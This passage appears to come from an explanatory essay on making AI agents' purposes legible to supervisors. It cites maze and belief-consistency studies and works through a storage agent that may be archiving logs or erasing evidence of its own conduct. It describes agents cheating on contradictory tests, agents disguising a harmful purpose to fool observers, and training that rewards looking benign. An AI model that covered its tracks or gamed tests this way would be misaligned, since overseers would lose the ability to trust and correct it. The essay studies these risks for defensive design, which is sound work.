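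An agent can also have the right information and act against it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model in a similar maze. In three cases they describe, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked one direction but moved that way anyway. They also used its choices to infer how much it valued each position. These values predicted 45% of its moves in new positions, but only 29% when it had to move without reasoning first. Guessing among four directions would predict 25%. The method only accounts for one step ahead, so a better one might find a clearer pattern in the model's choices.

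What the model wrote while reasoning strongly affected what it did. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence endorsing the model's second choice of move. When the model had originally ended up making a different move, it switched to the endorsed one every time if it had been less than 70% sure of its original move, and 62.5% of the time even if it had been at least 95% sure. Someone who saw only the moves could not tell why they had changed.

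More capable models may be easier to interpret. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 related questions about each of 500 cases in three fields. In the medical cases, for example, they asked how likely a patient was to have kidney disease and whether to order a test. If a model acts on a belief, a single number for each case should account for all its answers. For the most capable models, a number inferred from some of the answers put the cases in the right order on the remaining questions about 80 to 95% of the time. The weaker models were much less consistent. Asking one of the best models for a probability provided over 90% of the predictive value of the inferred number.

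These results fit the maze experiments if consistency improves with capability. However, Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions that depended on a yes-or-no fact, and a consistent belief about a patient's kidneys is different from a consistent purpose across a hundred tool calls. Reasoning also made the beliefs less stable. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they followed.

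### Archiving logs or erasing a record?

Suppose a company tells an agent to cut storage costs, and the agent opens a folder of old logs. It may be archiving them, which means moving them to cheaper storage. Or it may be erasing the record of something it did earlier. Either would free up space. The supervisor initially considers the two purposes equally likely. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration:

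| What the agent does | Probability if it is archiving | Probability if it is erasing a record | Posterior probability of archiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the files | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Copies the logs to an archive before deleting anything | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| Deletes the logs without copying them | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

Any agent would begin by listing the files, so the supervisor learns nothing about its purpose from that step. Copying the logs first is informative because it helps an agent that wants to keep them and mostly defeats the aim of one that wants to delete them.

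The inference fails if an agent with the other purpose would copy first just as often, perhaps because it plans to delete the archive later when nobody is looking. Both probabilities are then 0.8, and the posterior returns to 0.50. This can happen even if the agent isn't imitating anyone. An agent that wants both to save money and to get rid of one embarrassing file may sincerely archive the other logs.

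A supervisor makes a different error by overlooking a possible purpose. Suppose the agent might also want to leak the logs to an outsider, and would then copy them with a probability of, say, 0.9. If all three purposes are equally likely at first, then after the agent copies the logs, the probability is 0.44 that it is archiving them and 0.50 that it is leaking them. A supervisor who had never thought of a leak would put the probability of archiving at 0.89. The robot made the same mistake when it left the third bottle off its list.

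The supervisor's trust also matters. After months of honest archiving, the supervisor might put the prior probability of erasure at only 1%. If the agent then deletes the logs without copying them, the posterior probability rises to just 4%. The logs are already gone by this point, but 4% may be too low to prompt a check.

### Design implications for software agents

The storage example and the robot experiments suggest several rules for designers. These rules are extrapolations, since none of the language-model agent studies above tested them.

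An agent should take informative, reversible steps before irreversible ones. The storage agent could list the files, copy them, check the copy and report what it is about to remove before deleting anything. The supervisor would then get the evidence while the logs still existed. This order helps even if the evidence is worthless, because a copy made only for show still preserves the files. It helps more if the agent puts the copy somewhere it cannot delete from. Suppose an archiving agent would do this with probability 0.6 and an erasing agent with probability 0.02. The posterior probability of archiving would then be 0.97.

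Designers should also state which purposes an observer needs to tell apart, because each distinction requires different evidence. An observer can tell archiving from erasing by whether the agent copies the logs, archiving from leaking by where it sends them, and an informed deletion from a mistaken one by whether it checks for a backup. The list of purposes will never be complete, so it should include "something else".

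Legibility formulas only weakly matched people's guesses about robots, so a calculated posterior can't replace testing with real observers. The observer of a software agent may be another program, an engineer reading a log or a customer reading a summary. A tester could show each observer the first part of a run and ask an open question about what the agent is doing. As in a proper test of robot supervision, the tester should include some agents with the wrong purpose and count false alarms separately. The tester should repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes.

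Finally, when an agent departs from expected behavior to make its purpose clear, designers should limit how far it goes. Extra steps take time and lengthen a log that is already hard to read. An agent that checked its archive ten times would look broken, much like the symbolic planner that went in circles to raise its legibility score. Unusual steps are also a useful warning sign, and they lose that value if every agent takes them routinely. A cap on extra calls would play the same role as the robot's trust region, though the right cap would vary by task.

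### Stated reasons and another meaning of legibility

An agent can also say what it is doing, as a robot does with a light or spoken phrase. Bobadilla and colleagues built a *harness*, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, that runs a command only if the model gives a reason for it and labels it as one of seven types, such as collecting information or making a lasting change. The harness then compares the files before and after the command, which can reveal false labels, such as a read-only label on a command that changed a file.

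The researchers tested the harness on programming tasks in which the tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Two models completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. In 44 of these, the agent disclosed the cheating in the reasons it gave. For instance, one agent described replacing a formula with a table of the expected answers to pass the tests.

Comparing labels with effects exposed false labels in only three runs, and the agents had already disclosed the cheating in those runs. The 90% detection rate therefore depended entirely on agents disclosing their cheating. They had little to gain from hiding it, since the harness only recorded problems and did not act on them. The comparison also could not catch agents that tailored their code to the faulty tests, because they all did so with a file-editing tool, and the harness itself assigned the label for that tool.

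In discussions of how to govern AI agents, "legibility" can mean that people can understand an agent's planning, its choice of tools and the intermediate steps of its reasoning. The robotics sense is narrower and concerns how early an observer can infer the goal from behavior alone. Persiani and Hellström note that some researchers call legible planning "transparent planning", although many people would take "transparent" to mean that the agent explains itself.

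An agent's reasoning can be easy to follow even when its actions don't reveal its purpose, and the reverse is also possible. If the storage agent says it is removing logs older than 90 days to save money and immediately deletes them, its explanation is clear, but its actions are consistent with both an archiving policy and a cover-up. If it first copies the logs to an archive without explaining itself, its purpose is easier to infer, but observers don't know why it chose that archive or what else it considered.

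Bobadilla and colleagues cite research that supports using both an agent's reasoning and its actions as evidence. In one study, a monitor with access to a coding agent's reasoning detected cheating far better than one with access only to its actions. In another, models' written reasoning sometimes misrepresented the basis for their answers. Reasoning may therefore contain more information, but it can be checked against actions and their effects.

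### Would training reward the appearance of a good purpose?

The case for legible action is that it gives people early evidence of an agent's purpose that does not depend only on the agent's word. It can also help people who never see the agent's reasoning, such as a customer or the administrator of another company's system. A step such as copying the logs has real effects, so it can protect people as well as inform them.

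The main objection is that training an agent to act legibly could teach it to disguise its purpose. An engineer gives a robot's planner its goal, and the planner looks for a clear way to pursue it, but a language model's purposes may be shaped by the same training that teaches it to act legibly. Suppose that training rewards the agent whenever an observer concludes that it is archiving. An agent that wants to erase the record can earn the same reward by looking like an archiver. If agents of both kinds learn to copy first, the true posterior probability that an agent that copies first is archiving falls from 0.89 to 0.50, while a supervisor who relies on the old probabilities remains 89% sure.

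Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goals could behave well when that serves those goals. Starace and Soule warn that an agent could deliberately keep to behavior that fits many value systems, which is the kind of behavior their networks did worst on.

One reply is to enforce the important steps instead of leaving them to the agent. A harness could block the deletion of any log until it had verified a copy, so the agent would gain nothing by only appearing to preserve it. The record would be safe, but copying would reveal nothing about the agent's purpose, because every agent would have to do it. The supervisor would have to look for evidence in the choices the agent could still make freely.

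Another reply is to reward only signals that are hard to fake, such as handing control of the archive to someone else. An agent that does this can no longer erase the record, so an agent whose purpose is to erase the record can earn the reward only by making that purpose impossible to achieve. This works well against erasure but doesn't prevent a leak, so it protects only against purposes the designers have thought of.

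Designers could also train the agent only on its task and use legibility as a test. Researchers could give some agents a wrong purpose, apply the same training to all of them and see whether observers could still tell them apart. If not, researchers would learn that the agents' actions no longer revealed their purpose before anyone relied on them as a signal. But an agent that has picked up a bad purpose by accident may behave differently from one instructed to pursue it, just as a model playing an evil character differs from a model with evil values.
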